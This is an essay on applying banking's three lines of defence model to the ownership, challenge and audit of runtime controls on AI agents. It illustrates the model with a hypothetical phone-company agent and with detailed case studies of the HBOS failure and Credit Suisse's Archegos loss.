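# Who owns, challenges and audits the controls on AI agents: lessons from banking's three lines of defence

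## The three lines model and the controls on AI agents

The three lines model, or "three lines of defence", is a way to divide the work of managing risk in an organisation. The people who run an activity own its risks. A separate group, usually the risk and compliance departments, sets standards for them and questions their decisions. Internal auditors check both groups and report to the board of directors. Some British financial firms worked this way by 2003, and the model is now standard in banking. Companies that run AI agents face the problem the model was meant to solve. Someone has to write the rules on what an agent may do, and other people have to be able to dispute those rules and check whether they work.

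### What an agent does, and how a company limits it

A chatbot produces text, and in most office uses a person reads it before anything happens. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools. Suppose a phone company's customer complains about a lost connection. A chatbot can draft an apology for an employee to send, while an agent can look up the account, grant a credit on the next bill, send the apology and close the case before any employee has seen the complaint.

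Serine (2026), in *Is the Three Lines Model Still Valid in the Agentic Era?*, compares AI tools that draft text with systems that take action, from a compliance department's point of view. The main risk of a tool that drafts memos is bad content, which existing review can often handle. Once the system routes cases or triggers messages to customers, the company must be able to explain who owned the decision, who could have intervened and what evidence exists if the answer was wrong.

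Companies therefore put runtime controls around their agents. A runtime control is a measure that limits, checks, records or stops an agent's actions while the agent is working. (Training and testing, by contrast, mostly happen before the agent starts work.) The rules that the runtime controls enforce make up the control policy. For the phone company's agent, the policy might contain the following:

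- Permissions: the agent may read a customer's billing history but may not change the bank details on file.
- Spending or volume limits: the agent may grant credits of up to £50 on its own, and no more than £20,000 a day in total.
- Human approval: a credit above £50 waits until a supervisor agrees to it.
- Automated monitoring: a separate program watches the credits and raises an alarm if many of them go to newly opened accounts.
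- Logging: the system records every action the agent takes, with the time, the inputs and the result.
- Exceptions: after a network failure, a manager whom the policy names may raise the £50 limit for three days.
- Power to stop: the duty manager can cut the agent off from the billing system at any hour without asking anyone first.

Each entry contains a choice, such as picking £50 rather than £20 or £500, or deciding how many suspicious credits set off the alarm. The three lines model is a way to decide who should make these choices.

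### The three lines and the board above them

The best-known statement of the model is *The Three Lines of Defense in Effective Risk Management and Control* (2013), published by the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the international professional association for internal auditors. It divides functions into those that own and manage risks, those that oversee risks, and those that provide independent assurance. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which issues international standards for bank supervisors, uses the same division and describes the duties in more detail.

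The first line consists of the business units. Under the Basel Committee's *Operational risk* (2026), a business unit identifies its own risks, establishes controls against them, assesses whether those controls work, and reports the risk that remains. The guidelines cover losses from inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems, which would include losses from an agent that credits the wrong accounts. The case for putting controls in the business units is that they are close to the work. Arndorfer and Minto (2015), in *The “four lines of defence model” for financial institutions*, point out that staff who handle transactions every day know the workflow and its weak spots, so they can build fine-grained controls and notice trouble early.

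The second line consists of risk management, compliance and similar functions. They write the policies and standards, and independently assess the business unit's risks and key controls. They also challenge the unit, which means questioning a decision or control from outside the team that made it, with enough standing to change the result. The Basel Committee expects the second line to produce evidence of this challenge, so it is not enough for a risk officer to have unspoken doubts about a proposal.

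Internal audit is the third line. It provides assurance, which is an independent judgement for the board on whether controls work as described. The Basel Committee's *Internal audit and control frameworks* (2026) keeps auditors out of "designing, selecting, implementing or operating specific internal control measures". Managers may still ask auditors for their opinion, but they remain responsible for the controls. Auditors examine both the first and second lines, including whether the second is as independent in practice as it appears on the organisation chart.

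The board is separate from the three lines. Under the Basel Committee's *Corporate governance* (2026), it works with senior management and the chief risk officer to set the bank's risk appetite, which is the amount and kinds of risk the bank decides in advance it is willing to take. The board also oversees the people who have to stay within that risk appetite. The three lines report to the board through different channels.

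| Line | Who | Task | Reports to |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Business and engineering teams | Own the risks and the controls | Senior management |
| Second | Risk, compliance and similar functions | Set standards and challenge | Senior management, and the board's risk committee through the chief risk officer |
| Third | Internal audit | Give assurance on the other two | The board or its audit committee, with findings also going to senior management |

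The chief risk officer should report regularly to the risk committee on limits, breaches and plans to deal with them. The audit committee approves the internal auditors' plan and budget, and the head of internal audit tells that committee or the full board which findings management has failed to fix. Under the audit guidelines, the head of internal audit should also tell the board about any significant disagreement between senior management and the risk function over how much risk the bank is running, if the risk function has not already done so.

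Independence means different things in the second and third lines. The Basel Committee wants the operational risk function in larger banks to report separately from the units that generate the risk. This makes the function independent of the business, but it is still part of management. The IIA said in 2013 that second-line functions cannot offer the board a truly independent analysis, because they may step in and change controls themselves. It kept this view when it revised the model in 2020.

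### Building, operating, owning and challenging a control

Four parties can be responsible for the same control in different ways. An engineer built the £50 limit by writing the code that refuses a larger credit. A platform team operates it by keeping the code running and changing the number on request. The head of customer service owns it and has to answer for it if the agent gives money away, even without being able to read the code. A risk officer challenges it by asking why the figure is £50, and can get it lowered with a good enough argument. An auditor, who does none of these things, checks a sample of credits some months later to see whether the limit held.

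Outside suppliers can do the building and operating. The phone company might buy its agent from one supplier and run it on another's servers, but ownership stays within the company. Serine argues that the business team "cannot outsource accountability" to a vendor, a data science team or a policy document. The same follows from the Basel Committee's account of the first line, in which the unit that takes a risk remains accountable for managing it.

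Operating and challenging are harder to keep apart, particularly with software. The IIA's 2013 paper already allowed the second line to help build first-line controls as well as monitor them. *Unpicking the three lines*, from the British accountancy institute ICAEW, observes that second-line compliance checks are now often automatic and run alongside the first line's work, continuously or in real time. For an AI agent, a compliance team could run a program that screens every message before it reaches a customer. The team would then be operating a control within the business process, and if the program let bad messages through, the team would have to criticise its own control as part of its job of criticising weak ones.

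The Basel Committee says that where one business unit contains both first-line and second-line functions, the bank should document which is which and stress the independence of the second line. That helps with the organisation chart but leaves open who challenges the screening program. It could be another part of the second line, which might not understand the program, or internal audit, which usually comes later and is not allowed to redesign it.

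### Where the model came from

Nobody knows who invented the three lines model. *Three Lines of Defence* (Davies and Zhivitskaya, 2018) calls its origins "opaque" and its effectiveness "untested". *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) mentions theories that trace it to the military, sport or quality control, and says it probably began in the late 1990s or early 2000s.

The British regulatory record of the three lines model starts in 2003. That year the Financial Services Authority, then the UK's financial regulator, noted in a policy statement on operational risk that a number of firms had adopted a "three lines of defence" approach. Business managers were the first line, risk functions the second and internal audit the third, and each line reported to different executives. Turner (2022), in *Three lines of defence*, takes the statement as a sign that firms were using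 the model before any regulator required it.

Banking supervisors endorsed the three lines model after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. The Basel Committee's *Review of the Principles for the Sound Management of Operational Risk* traces the Committee's guidance on the three lines to principles it published in June 2011. The IIA's paper followed in January 2013, and within three years Arndorfer and Minto called it the most common benchmark for assigning control and risk duties.

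Many organisations have adopted the three lines model. Schuett cites a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals in 166 countries, in which 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. In a 2021 survey of heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, the figure was 88%, and 96% among financial institutions. The respondents were all auditors, who have their own role in the model, and an organisation can have three lines on paper that work badly in practice. As of 2022, Schuett found no public sign that the big technology companies or the AI research labs had adopted the model, although the technology companies did seem to have internal audit functions.

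Schuett also looked for high-quality studies of whether the three lines model reduces risk and found none, so the most useful evidence is the records of individual firms. Bank failures are a skewed sample, because nobody holds an inquiry into a loss that a risk officer prevented, but they can still show where a division of duties fails.

### Who decides, who can object and who verifies

The things to establish for each part of an agent's control policy are who decides the rule, who can object with some chance of changing it, and who checks afterwards that the control did what the rule required. The labels "first line" and "second line" are not enough to establish this.

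In the phone company example, the security team might write the agent's permission rules while a platform team runs the software that enforces them. After a storm, the customer service team asks for a one-weekend exception that would let the agent grant credits of up to £200 and read home addresses to match customers to the areas that lost service.

It is unclear which line the security team belongs to. The IIA's 2013 diagram of the model lists security in the second line. In its guidelines, the Basel Committee counts "Operations and Technology" as part of the business units, which would make a technology team first line, but it also names IT among the "corporate control groups" that support the risk function. A Risk.net article, *The three lines of defence*, says that in banks it is easy to see where a bond trader or an internal auditor belongs, but much harder to place information security.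 If the security team is second line, it has designed a working control and is therefore less independent of it. If it is first line, the permission rules may have gone live without a challenge from anyone outside the teams that built them.

It is harder to say who should approve the exception. Customer service owns the outcome and will bear the cost of the credits, but it is also the team asking for the exception. The security team understands the danger of exposing addresses but gains little from happier customers, so it has good reason to refuse. The platform team has no stake in the decision, but only it can change the setting. If the policy names no approver and someone senior calls on a Friday evening, the platform engineer on duty will probably make the decision.

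Serine proposes a division of responsibilities that would help. The first line defines where the system stops and a person must decide, including how many exceptions should pause the process. The second line sets the triggers for review and escalation and says what evidence the company must keep. This is a practitioner's argument, not a finding about how firms behave. It also leaves an overlap, because both lines set thresholds for the same agent. For example, a temporary rise from £50 to £200 changes the first line's boundary and may also trigger a second-line review.

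Verification depends on the earlier answers. Serine proposes that auditors ask whether exceptions were visible and approved, and whether logs are kept long enough to reconstruct a case. (The EU's AI Act requires companies that use high-risk AI systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months.) At the phone company, an auditor who arrives in the spring can see from the logs that the limit went up on a Friday and came down on a Monday, but cannot tell whether the right person agreed to the change, because nobody had written down who that person was.

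## HBOS: loan quality that risk and audit each left to others

Halifax and Bank of Scotland merged in 2001 to form HBOS. The new bank was the UK's largest mortgage lender for most of the years before the financial crisis, and it also lent heavily to property companies. It needed emergency funding from the Bank of England in October 2008. When Lloyds TSB completed its takeover of HBOS in January 2009, the government acquired about 43% of the merged group's shares.

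The fullest account of the bank's controls is *The failure of HBOS plc (HBOS)* (2015), by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA). These two regulators had by then replaced the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which supervised HBOS while it was failing.

Between 2008 and 2011 HBOS recognised £52.6 billion of impairment losses, which are write-downs on loans and securities that a bank no longer expects to recover in full. The Corporate Division, which lent to businesses, lost £21.9 billion, or 18% of its loans at the end of 2008. The International Division lost £15.5 billion, or 25%, while the much larger Retail Division lost 3%. The FSA's *Final Notice* (2012), which publicly censured the HBOS company that made the corporate loans, reports that about three quarters of the Corporate Division's lending was below investment grade, meaning that the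 borrowers were a speculative risk. HBOS ran out of cash because the markets stopped lending to it, which the FCA and PRA attribute largely to doubts about what was on its balance sheet.

### Three checks on a large loan

HBOS ran as a federation in which the head of each division had wide freedom to manage it, and the bank arranged its three lines to match. The first line was the divisional chief executives and the risk staff and risk committees inside each division. The second was mainly Group Risk, the central risk department, along with the finance director and the group chief executive. The third was internal audit, the board's audit committee and a "risk control committee" for each division. The Corporate Division's own risk department was therefore part of the first line. It reported to the division's chief executive, Peter Cummings, as the FSA noted when it fined him £500,000 and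 banned him from senior posts in banking.

A corporate loan started with a relationship manager, who looked after the client and did much of the credit analysis. Loans above £75 million went to a committee that Cummings chaired. The FSA counted 199 of these approvals in 2006 and 361 in 2007, about seven a week. It found that the committee had less time for each one as the deals grew in number and complexity. The division also judged loans one at a time, without considering in detail how another property loan would affect a portfolio that was already more than half commercial property.

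In practice the heads of the Corporate and International divisions signed off large loans in each other's division. Although this put an outsider's signature on each loan, neither head had much reason to be strict. Both divisions were expanding fast in commercial property under ambitious growth targets, and each head needed the other's signature for his own deals.

Group Risk tested a sample of loans after the business had approved them, to see whether it had followed the approval process. This would show that the right people had signed, but not that the borrower was likely to repay. Group Risk also received monthly reports on credit quality and periodically reviewed how the divisions managed credit. The FSA found that Group Risk had too few people and too little expertise to make those reviews effective.

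Internal audit did not assess the quality of credit decisions, because it believed Group Risk or the business had the necessary expertise. The accountancy firm PwC reported in a July 2007 review of internal audit that the business thought the credit team in Group Risk was providing most of the assurance. As a result, only the people who made the loans regularly judged them. The FCA and PRA call this a "fundamental gap" and say it allowed lending decisions in the Corporate and International divisions to get worse largely unchecked. The FSA called it an "underlap" between Group Risk and internal audit.

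### Auditing the procedure and auditing the decision

Suppose the Corporate Division lent £100 million to a house builder that could repay only if property prices kept rising. An auditor who checks only whether the file follows the rules would pass the loan, because the committee had the authority to lend that much, the file contains a valuation, and the papers were signed before the money went out.

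An auditor checking the quality of decisions gives the same file to an experienced lender who had no part in the deal. The lender asks whether the loan made sense given what the bank knew at the time, for example whether the valuation was realistic and how much the bank would lose if prices fell by a fifth. The loan probably fails this test, even though the house builder has never missed a payment.

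A bank needs to make this judgement before borrowers start to default. The Corporate Division's managers cited low losses as evidence that their lending was sound, but weak borrowers can often refinance in a rising market, and the FCA and PRA point out that rapid refinancing could hide poor loans. HBOS did not regularly revalue the property that secured its loans. When it revalued its property investment portfolio in early 2008, the share of the portfolio with loans larger than the property's value rose from 4% to 14%. An independent reviewer could have asked for that revaluation years earlier.

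The FCA and PRA consider it a mistake that HBOS's internal audit did not review credit decisions. The function did have a reason, since it was short of staff and skills. PwC counted 171 full-time staff, about 16 fewer than it would have expected, and found that 68% held a relevant professional qualification, against more than 80% in leading audit departments. One of the function's leaders said they lacked the staff and skills to carry out the audit plan for the Corporate Division. Auditors who cannot follow a complicated property deal add little by challenging it, but a bank can hire people who can, or borrow them from a part of the business with no stake in the loan. Reviewing completed loans would not have compromised the auditors' independence either, because it would not have made them part of the lending process.

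PwC's review also concluded that internal audit was fulfilling its mandate. This finding was procedural too, because an audit team can fulfil its mandate even if the mandate omits the bank's largest risk.

HBOS could not rely on its procedural checks either. In March 2007 it discovered that a senior employee in its Reading office had been approving loans beyond his authority for at least three years. He had lent to companies in distress and brought in a firm of turnaround advisers with which he had a potentially improper link. The FSA reports that the bank took a charge of £76 million by the middle of the year and £240 million by the end of it. A procedural check should catch a breach of a simple rule on lending limits, but Group Risk missed it in every annual review of loan provisions from 2003 to 2007. Internal audit was not reviewing credit, and it had failed to get a known weakness in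 access controls fixed.

### Why objections had so little effect

PwC reviewed the bank's whole system of risk management for the FSA in 2004. Its report supported the three lines arrangement, provided that the central functions challenged the divisions rigorously and had "teeth". Later that year the FSA found that Group Risk still lacked the necessary influence over the business, as Compliance Monitor's *Right man for the job* recounts.

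HBOS appointed its first group risk director in January 2005. She had a background in sales and moved to a more senior job after about a year. Her successor stayed for 18 months. In all, three people held the post in three years, and none had a background in risk. The FCA and PRA accept that a risk director can manage without deep technical knowledge if specialists provide it, but the three most senior and best-qualified risk staff at HBOS had all left by the end of 2005.

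The first director described her role as "an influence" and not "an authority", and said that Group Risk had no veto over any decision. In March 2007 Group Risk advised the bank to avoid further growth in leveraged lending (loans to companies already heavily in debt). The Corporate Division's profit growth target for that year was then 22%. The bank raised it to 30% in April and 35% in June.

Group Risk relied heavily on limits for each industry sector to restrain the divisions' lending. When lending reached or exceeded a limit, the group credit risk committee typically raised the limit without enough thought about the extra risk, so the limits usually didn't stop the divisions from lending more.

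Inside the divisions, the pay of risk staff depended on the results of the division whose risks they were meant to control. The FCA and PRA reasonably say this could have compromised their objectivity, but it was not the only problem. Managers were also free to ignore good advice that risk staff gave despite their incentives. In December 2008 the Corporate Division's risk staff estimated that the bank should set aside between £4.5 billion and £6.4 billion for bad loans, and warned against choosing the low end. The bank chose the low end, and after the takeover Lloyds put the division's losses for the year at £6.7 billion.

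People inside HBOS knew that the lines were unclear. In 2006 an internal audit review of Group Risk found confusion over "who does what and why" and significant overlap between the second and third lines' work. In 2008 another internal review called for clearer roles. Despite the overlap, neither function was judging loans. Two departments can easily duplicate each other's checks on process while both leave out the harder task, especially if each thinks it belongs to the other.

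The audit committee could have noticed this but did not. In 2007 internal audit gave HBOS's project to prepare for Basel II a red rating, its worst, for eight months in a row. Basel II was a set of international rules that allowed banks to calculate their capital needs with their own risk models. The committee's minutes contain no real criticism of the delay, and a reader would have had to go back through all the earlier minutes to see that the rating kept recurring. Only one of the committee's six members in the years before the failure had experience of running a bank's operations, and he joined in 2007.

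A former head of financial and operational risk said that the second line came under pressure to agree a position with the divisions before the non-executive directors on the divisional committees met. If so, these directors often heard a settled view and had no way to know that anyone had disagreed.

### Was the design sound?

HBOS's arrangements can be defended as a good design that people carried out badly. The bank's 2008 review took this view, calling the principles of the three lines "fit for purpose". The FCA and PRA come close to it, saying that the model appeared to suit the group and mostly criticising its implementation. Some of the facts support this view, since HBOS could have kept a risk director for longer than 18 months, refused to raise a limit or asked about the red project in its third month, all without changing its organisation chart.

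Better execution would not have closed the gap in loan checks. If every function had done its assigned work perfectly, Group Risk would have confirmed that each sampled loan had gone through the approval process, and internal audit would have completed a plan that excluded credit decisions, so nobody would have independently judged the loans. The pay of divisional risk staff, their reporting lines and the missing veto were also choices about how to organise the bank, which better execution would not have changed either. The FCA and PRA say that HBOS fitted the model to its federal structure more than to the needs of risk management. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, a committee of MPs and peers, called the weaknesses of group risk "a matter of design, not accident", as quoted in the UK Parliament's *Failure of HBOS linked to “colossal failure of senior management and the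 Board”* (2013).

PwC endorsed the design in 2004, but said it would work only if the central functions had enforcement powers. The design gave them none, so the endorsement is weaker support than it first appears.

A narrower defence of the three lines model is more convincing. HBOS's design was one bank's version, and the general model does not require auditors to leave out the largest risk. Another bank could use the same three lines and assign someone to review loans. But the model did nothing to prevent the gap, because each function could limit its own work and assume that another covered the rest.

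It is also uncertain whether an independent loan reviewer would have saved HBOS. The FCA and PRA place ultimate responsibility on the board, which approved the growth strategy and knew much about the Corporate Division's risks. A reviewer with no more authority than Group Risk might have had no more success. But management was telling the directors that the division was cautious and its loans were sound. A sample of loans that an outsider had judged bad would have been harder to dismiss than a general warning about the market, and in 2005 or 2006 the bank would have had time to slow down.

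### When an agent's approvals are recorded but wrong

An auditor of AI agents can easily repeat Group Risk's mistake. In the phone company example, a supervisor has to approve any credit above £50. The auditor picks 60 of these credits, sees in the log that a supervisor approved each one before the agent paid it, and reports that the control works. But the supervisor may have approved 300 requests that day, spending a few seconds on each and relying on summaries the agent wrote. If the agent misread the records of which areas lost service, all 60 credits could have a valid approval and still be wrong.

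To audit the decisions themselves, the auditor could ask someone outside customer service who understands billing to decide the same 60 cases without seeing the supervisor's answers. The share of cases in which the two disagree gives a rough estimate of how often the approvals are wrong. The sample should also include requests the supervisor refused and credits under £50 that the agent granted without asking anyone.

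This is possible only if the log contains what the supervisor saw, including the complaint, the account history and the agent's summary. Many approval logs could pass a procedural audit with just a name, a time and the word "approved", so the company has to decide before the agent starts work what the log will record.

Reviewing decisions takes more work than checking the log, and it needs knowledge that internal audit may not have, so people will be tempted to leave it to someone else. Customer service may assume that the compliance team's monitoring program catches bad credits, while the compliance team assumes that the supervisors do. The auditor can test for this by asking who, outside the team that grants the credits, judges whether they were right. If nobody can name anyone, the auditor should report that to the audit committee, even when every approval in the log is in order.

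## Credit Suisse and Archegos: limits breached and not enforced

Credit Suisse, a large Swiss bank, had two teams watching its client Archegos Capital Management, whereas at HBOS nobody outside the lending business judged the loans. Both teams could see that Archegos was far over its limits, but the bank still lost about $5.5 billion when Archegos defaulted in March 2021. Credit Suisse had earned about $16 million from Archegos in 2020.

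Archegos was a family office, a firm that invests a private fortune. It managed the money of Bill Hwang, a former New York hedge fund manager whose earlier fund had pleaded guilty to wire fraud in 2012. The most detailed account of the loss is Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021). A special committee of four directors produced it with the law firm Paul, Weiss, after more than 80 interviews with current and former staff.

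### Margin and potential exposure

Archegos bet on share prices mainly through total return swaps. In these contracts, the client pays the bank interest plus any fall in a share's price, and the bank pays the client any rise. The bank usually buys the same shares, so that its gains and losses on them cancel those on the swap. But if the shares fall and the client can't pay, the bank has to sell them at a loss.

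To cover that loss, the bank takes collateral, called margin, from the client. Suppose a client bets on $25,000 of shares and the margin is 20%, or $5,000. The shares rise to $30,000, so the bank owes the client the $5,000 gain. Under dynamic margin, which the bank recalculates as the portfolio changes, the client must add $1,000 to get back to 20%. Under static margin, the client adds nothing, and the original $5,000 covers only 16.7% of the $30,000 bet. Archegos had static margin on its swaps, which typically ran for two years, so its margin fell as a percentage of its bets when they rose in value.

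The bank had two main measures of how much it could lose on Archegos, each with a limit. Potential exposure was an estimate of the loss, after margin, if Archegos defaulted. The bank calculated it at a 95% confidence level, which leaves out the most extreme losses. Scenario exposure was the loss, after margin, in a hypothetical market crash.

### Two risk teams and one client

Archegos was a client of Prime Services, the business that financed hedge funds. Prime Services had its own first-line risk unit, which set margins, discussed them with clients and monitored whether clients stayed within their limits. The unit's head reported to the managers of Prime Services.

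The credit risk department was in the second line, independent of the business. It rated each client and set the limits, but it depended on the business to bring a client back under them. Its systems showed only the total size of a client's holdings, so it had to ask the business's risk unit for details of individual positions or for a special crash test.

### Concessions from 2017 to 2019

In 2017 Archegos's ordinary share account was so heavily weighted towards bets on rising prices that it triggered a 10% margin add-on. Archegos asked Credit Suisse to waive the add-on because its swaps at the time mostly bet on falling prices and offset the account. Both risk teams agreed, provided that no more than 75% of the combined portfolio bet in one direction. By November the figure was 77%. The business's risk unit asked Archegos to add $100 million of bets on falling prices, Archegos declined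 for tax reasons, and the unit waived the breach. The figure reached 82% and stayed above the cap until the spring of 2018. The bank gave Archegos grace periods of up to five months in such cases and never brought back the add-on.

Archegos then asked for lower margins on its swaps, which had been 15–25%, saying that another bank offered better terms. In 2019 Credit Suisse cut the standard rate to 7.5% and applied the cut to existing swaps too, so it had to return margin to Archegos.

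In return, Archegos would pay extra margin on positions too large to sell quickly, starting at two days' normal trading in the share, and the bank gained a contractual right to raise margins at its discretion. The credit risk department approved the cut partly because of these protections, but the bank used neither. The extra charges existed only in an email exchange, and nobody set up a way to track when they were due. Staff in the business regarded the right to raise margins as a "nuclear" option that could end the relationship. The PRA, which fined two of the bank's UK companies in 2023, found that the companies had raised margins only when the client agreed.

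### Breaches in 2020

In February 2020 the head of the business's risk unit died in an accident. The business's managers replaced him with a salesman who had never held a risk job. The salesman had handled the Archegos account for several years and remained Archegos's main contact. In September a credit risk analyst wrote to his supervisor that everyone he would trust to "have a backbone and push back" had left the unit.

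By May 2020 Archegos was also using its swaps to bet on rising prices. The swaps no longer offset its other positions, so the low margin was no longer justified. Credit Suisse's exposure to Archegos grew far beyond the bank's limits.

| Date | Measure | Exposure | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Potential exposure | $203 million | $20 million |
| July 2020 | Severe crash | $828 million | $250 million |
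| August 2020 | Potential exposure | $528 million | $20 million |
| September 2020 | Milder crash | $395 million | $250 million |
| February 2021 | Potential exposure | $529 million | $50 million |
| February 2021 | Severe crash | About $1.4 billion | $500 million |

The table includes a milder crash because the new head of the risk unit proposed a test that assumed a 20% fall in developed markets instead of the usual 30%. The credit risk department agreed and used the milder test until February 2021, but Archegos was over the limit on that test too.

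The department did sometimes object. On 1 September 2020 its analyst told the business's risk unit that, at existing margins, his department was "beyond full" on Archegos's bets on rising prices. Eight days later the business renewed six of these swaps, worth $78 million, for two more years at a 7.5% margin.

A month later the credit risk department itself asked for an exception. Archegos's swaps were on the books of a UK subsidiary, which allowed $400 million of exposure under another crash test, but Archegos had reached $799 million. The department requested a temporary limit of $900 million, warning that a sudden margin increase could cause "irreversible damage" to the client relationship. The proposed limit was only $100 million below the subsidiary's limit for AAA-rated clearing houses and important governments, according to the PRA. The UK credit risk team had noted some drawbacks,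 but nobody told the senior risk managers, who approved the request the same day. The bank later extended the exception to the end of December. It then finished moving Archegos to a second UK subsidiary with a standard limit of $800 million, which Archegos exceeded immediately.

Early in 2021 the credit risk department downgraded Archegos's credit rating. It also raised Archegos's potential exposure limit from $20 million to $50 million, although the bank's guideline for clients with the new rating was $10 million.

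### The committee and the failed move to dynamic margin

Credit Suisse had received a warning in March 2020, when it lost $214 million after Malachite, a hedge fund that, like Archegos, had static margin, breached its limits and then defaulted. In response, the bank set up a committee of senior business and risk managers to review clients whose risk looked high for the revenue they brought in.

The credit risk department put Archegos on the agenda of the committee's first meeting, on 29 September 2020. The managers heard that the two risk teams had already agreed on a plan. They asked the department to report any changes and come back at a future meeting, but did not set a date. One member later said the committee had no "teeth". PwC had used the same word in 2004 to describe what the central functions at HBOS needed.

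The committee did not discuss Archegos again until 8 March 2021. By then, Archegos's positions with the swaps desk were worth about $20 billion, compared with $5 billion for the next largest client. This time the committee told the head of the business's risk unit to move Archegos to dynamic margin within a couple of weeks. If he had made no progress by the middle of the following week, he was to ask for $250 million of extra margin.

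The $250 million figure was far too low. In February the bank's software team had calculated that Archegos would owe another $3 billion if its swaps followed the dynamic rules already in force for its share account. Credit Suisse's special committee found no evidence that the head of the risk unit passed this number to the credit risk department. He had an analyst draft softer rules, which would have required about $1.3 billion. Archegos did not respond to the proposal for weeks and later cancelled three calls about it. None of the managers at the March meeting could recall where the $250 million came from, and the bank never collected it.

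Meanwhile, between 11 and 19 March, Archegos withdrew $2.4 billion of past gains that it had left with the bank, and both risk teams approved every payment. The bank had a legal duty to pay, but it could have demanded new margin on three days' notice. The special committee saw no evidence that anyone considered this.

Archegos's largest holding, the media company ViacomCBS, fell sharply in the week of 22 March. On 25 March Credit Suisse demanded more than $2.8 billion. Archegos had no cash left, and the bank declared it in default the next morning.

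Several other banks had financed similar bets. Nomura lost about $2.9 billion, while Goldman Sachs, Deutsche Bank and Wells Fargo reported immaterial losses. Archegos had told Credit Suisse in October 2020 that all its other banks used some form of dynamic or combined margin. Thin margin was probably a major reason Credit Suisse lost the most, although how quickly each bank sold its shares also mattered.

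### Who was in charge, and who could have stopped the trades

Prime Services had two co-heads, and neither thought he was responsible for American swap clients such as Archegos. The New York co-head said he ran share lending and had no responsibility for swaps anywhere. The London co-head said they had divided the work by region during the pandemic, which made American clients his colleague's job. Both said they had not been particularly familiar with Archegos, although they had received a weekly risk report covering it since November 2019.

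Several other people could have intervened. The bank's credit standards made the business responsible for checking that a client had room under its limits before adding risk, but the traders did not check and left credit risk entirely to the business's risk unit. Very large swaps also needed approval from a risk committee within Prime Services. The traders asked for it for only some of the Archegos trades, and the committee stopped holding its quarterly meetings in 2020.

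When someone did give an order to stop, it did not always reach the right person. On 12 March 2021 an analyst in the risk unit told a trader not to renew $13 billion of Archegos's swaps during the margin talks. A junior employee had already entered the renewal, and a second trader, who had not seen the message, confirmed it. The mistake did not affect the final loss, because even without the renewal the swaps would have run until the end of March, after the default.

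Higher up, the investment bank's chief risk officer co-chaired the client review committee. He held the same post at the two UK subsidiaries, so he also approved their temporary limits, which a separate officer might have challenged. The investment bank's chief executive and the group's chief risk officer both recalled first hearing of Archegos on the evening of 24 March. The board's papers had mentioned it once, on page 47 of an appendix. The Risk.net article *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse’s Archegos mess* points to another possible check that the bank's inquiry left out. US rules require the board or chief executive of a swap dealer to review quarterly risk reports, and it is not known who did this at Credit Suisse.

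Credit Suisse punished 23 people. It dismissed nine of them and imposed about $70 million in financial penalties, partly by reclaiming pay. In July 2023, after UBS had taken over the bank, the Federal Reserve imposed a fine of $268.5 million (Federal Reserve Board, 2023) and the PRA imposed one of £87 million. FINMA, the Swiss regulator, opened proceedings against a former manager (*Archegos*, 2023). It also ordered UBS to set certain staff's bonuses only after a control function had assessed the risks they had taken. The Federal Reserve's order ended in May 2026 (Federal Reserve Board, 2026).

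### The bank detected the risk

The special committee concluded that the risks "were identified and were conspicuous", and that the failure was not acting on them. The regulators largely agreed, so this conclusion doesn't rest only on a committee of the bank's own directors, who might be expected to prefer it to one that blamed the design of the controls. The Federal Reserve's order, as quoted in Investment Executive's *UBS sanctioned for Credit Suisse’s Archegos failures*, refers to "repeated escalation of red flags by staff to multiple levels of management".

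The bank's risk measurements were flawed. It changed its model of potential exposure in January 2020, and staff came to distrust the new figures because of errors in them. They often spent weeks checking a large number, or just discounted it. The model also put Archegos's potential exposure at close to zero in early March 2021, three weeks before the default. In the crash tests, all shares in a market fell together, so bets against the whole market made Archegos look safer, although they gave little protection against a collapse in ViacomCBS alone. Nobody at the bank could have foreseen a loss of $5.5 billion from these reports, but staff could see that Archegos was several times over its limits on two measures, which was reason enough to stop adding to its positions.

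Internal audit detected the problem too. In October 2020 it gave the credit risk department's oversight of trading clients a "C-". The auditors counted 180 open breaches caused by new trading or collateral movements, which had been open for 47 days on average, and another 824 caused by market movements, which had been open for 100 days on average. They blamed the delays partly on the lack of deadlines for fixing breaches. Credit Suisse's auditors did better than those at HBOS, who did not look at credit decisions at all, but the bank had still not fixed the problem when Archegos defaulted.

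With about a thousand breaches open at once, staff could learn very little from a new one. Some of the limits may have been too low. A $20 million limit was tiny for a client with more than $9 billion of positions, and staff had reasons to doubt the model behind it. The bank should have openly replaced the limit with one it would enforce if the limit was wrong, or made the business reduce its exposure if it was right, but for most of 2020 it did neither.

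### How an exception becomes permanent

The credit risk department set the limits, and the business was supposed to enforce them. When Archegos breached a limit, the two teams discussed it, and the business could prolong the discussion without penalty while Archegos's positions kept growing. The limits were therefore only advice to the business. Raising a limit, as HBOS also did with its lending limits, makes the reports look better without making the bank safer. FINMA observed that the increases at Credit Suisse reduced the overruns while the actual risk of loss grew.

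Most of the exceptions came with a safeguard, but each safeguard was incomplete or not enforced. The 2017 waiver had a clear condition, the 75% cap, but nothing happened automatically when Archegos broke it. The 2019 margin cut specified a consequence, but nobody was responsible for applying it. The temporary limit of October 2020 had an expiry date, but the bank extended the limit when that date came. In March 2021 the committee named a responsible person, a date and a sum of money, but the date passed without the bank collecting the money, and no one outside the business stepped in.

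An exception therefore needs an owner, an expiry date and a consequence that takes effect unless someone with authority stops it. After the loss, Credit Suisse began introducing a rule under which larger breaches of potential exposure limits would go to the executive board, and then to the board's risk committee, if staff had not fixed them within five days. If the business appealed a risk decision to a more senior risk manager, the chair of that committee would have to be told.

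These reports are automatic, but the bank had reasons not to make cuts in exposure automatic too. A client can breach a limit if the market moves, even without making a new trade. In February 2021 an analyst in the business's risk unit warned that if all of Archegos's banks raised margins at once, they could force it to sell everything. The special committee declined to guess how much an earlier response would have saved. But the risk the analyst described was also a reason to act in the summer of 2020, when the positions were less than half as large and the bank could have asked Archegos for much less.

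### Alerts and limits on an agent

The phone company's agent can grant at most £20,000 of credits a day. Suppose the compliance team set this limit, while the customer service team runs the agent and receives the alerts. After a storm, customer service gets permission to raise the limit to £60,000 for three days. Complaints are still queued on the fourth day, so a manager asks for another week. If the exception is just a changed number in the settings, the limit will probably still be £60,000 months later.

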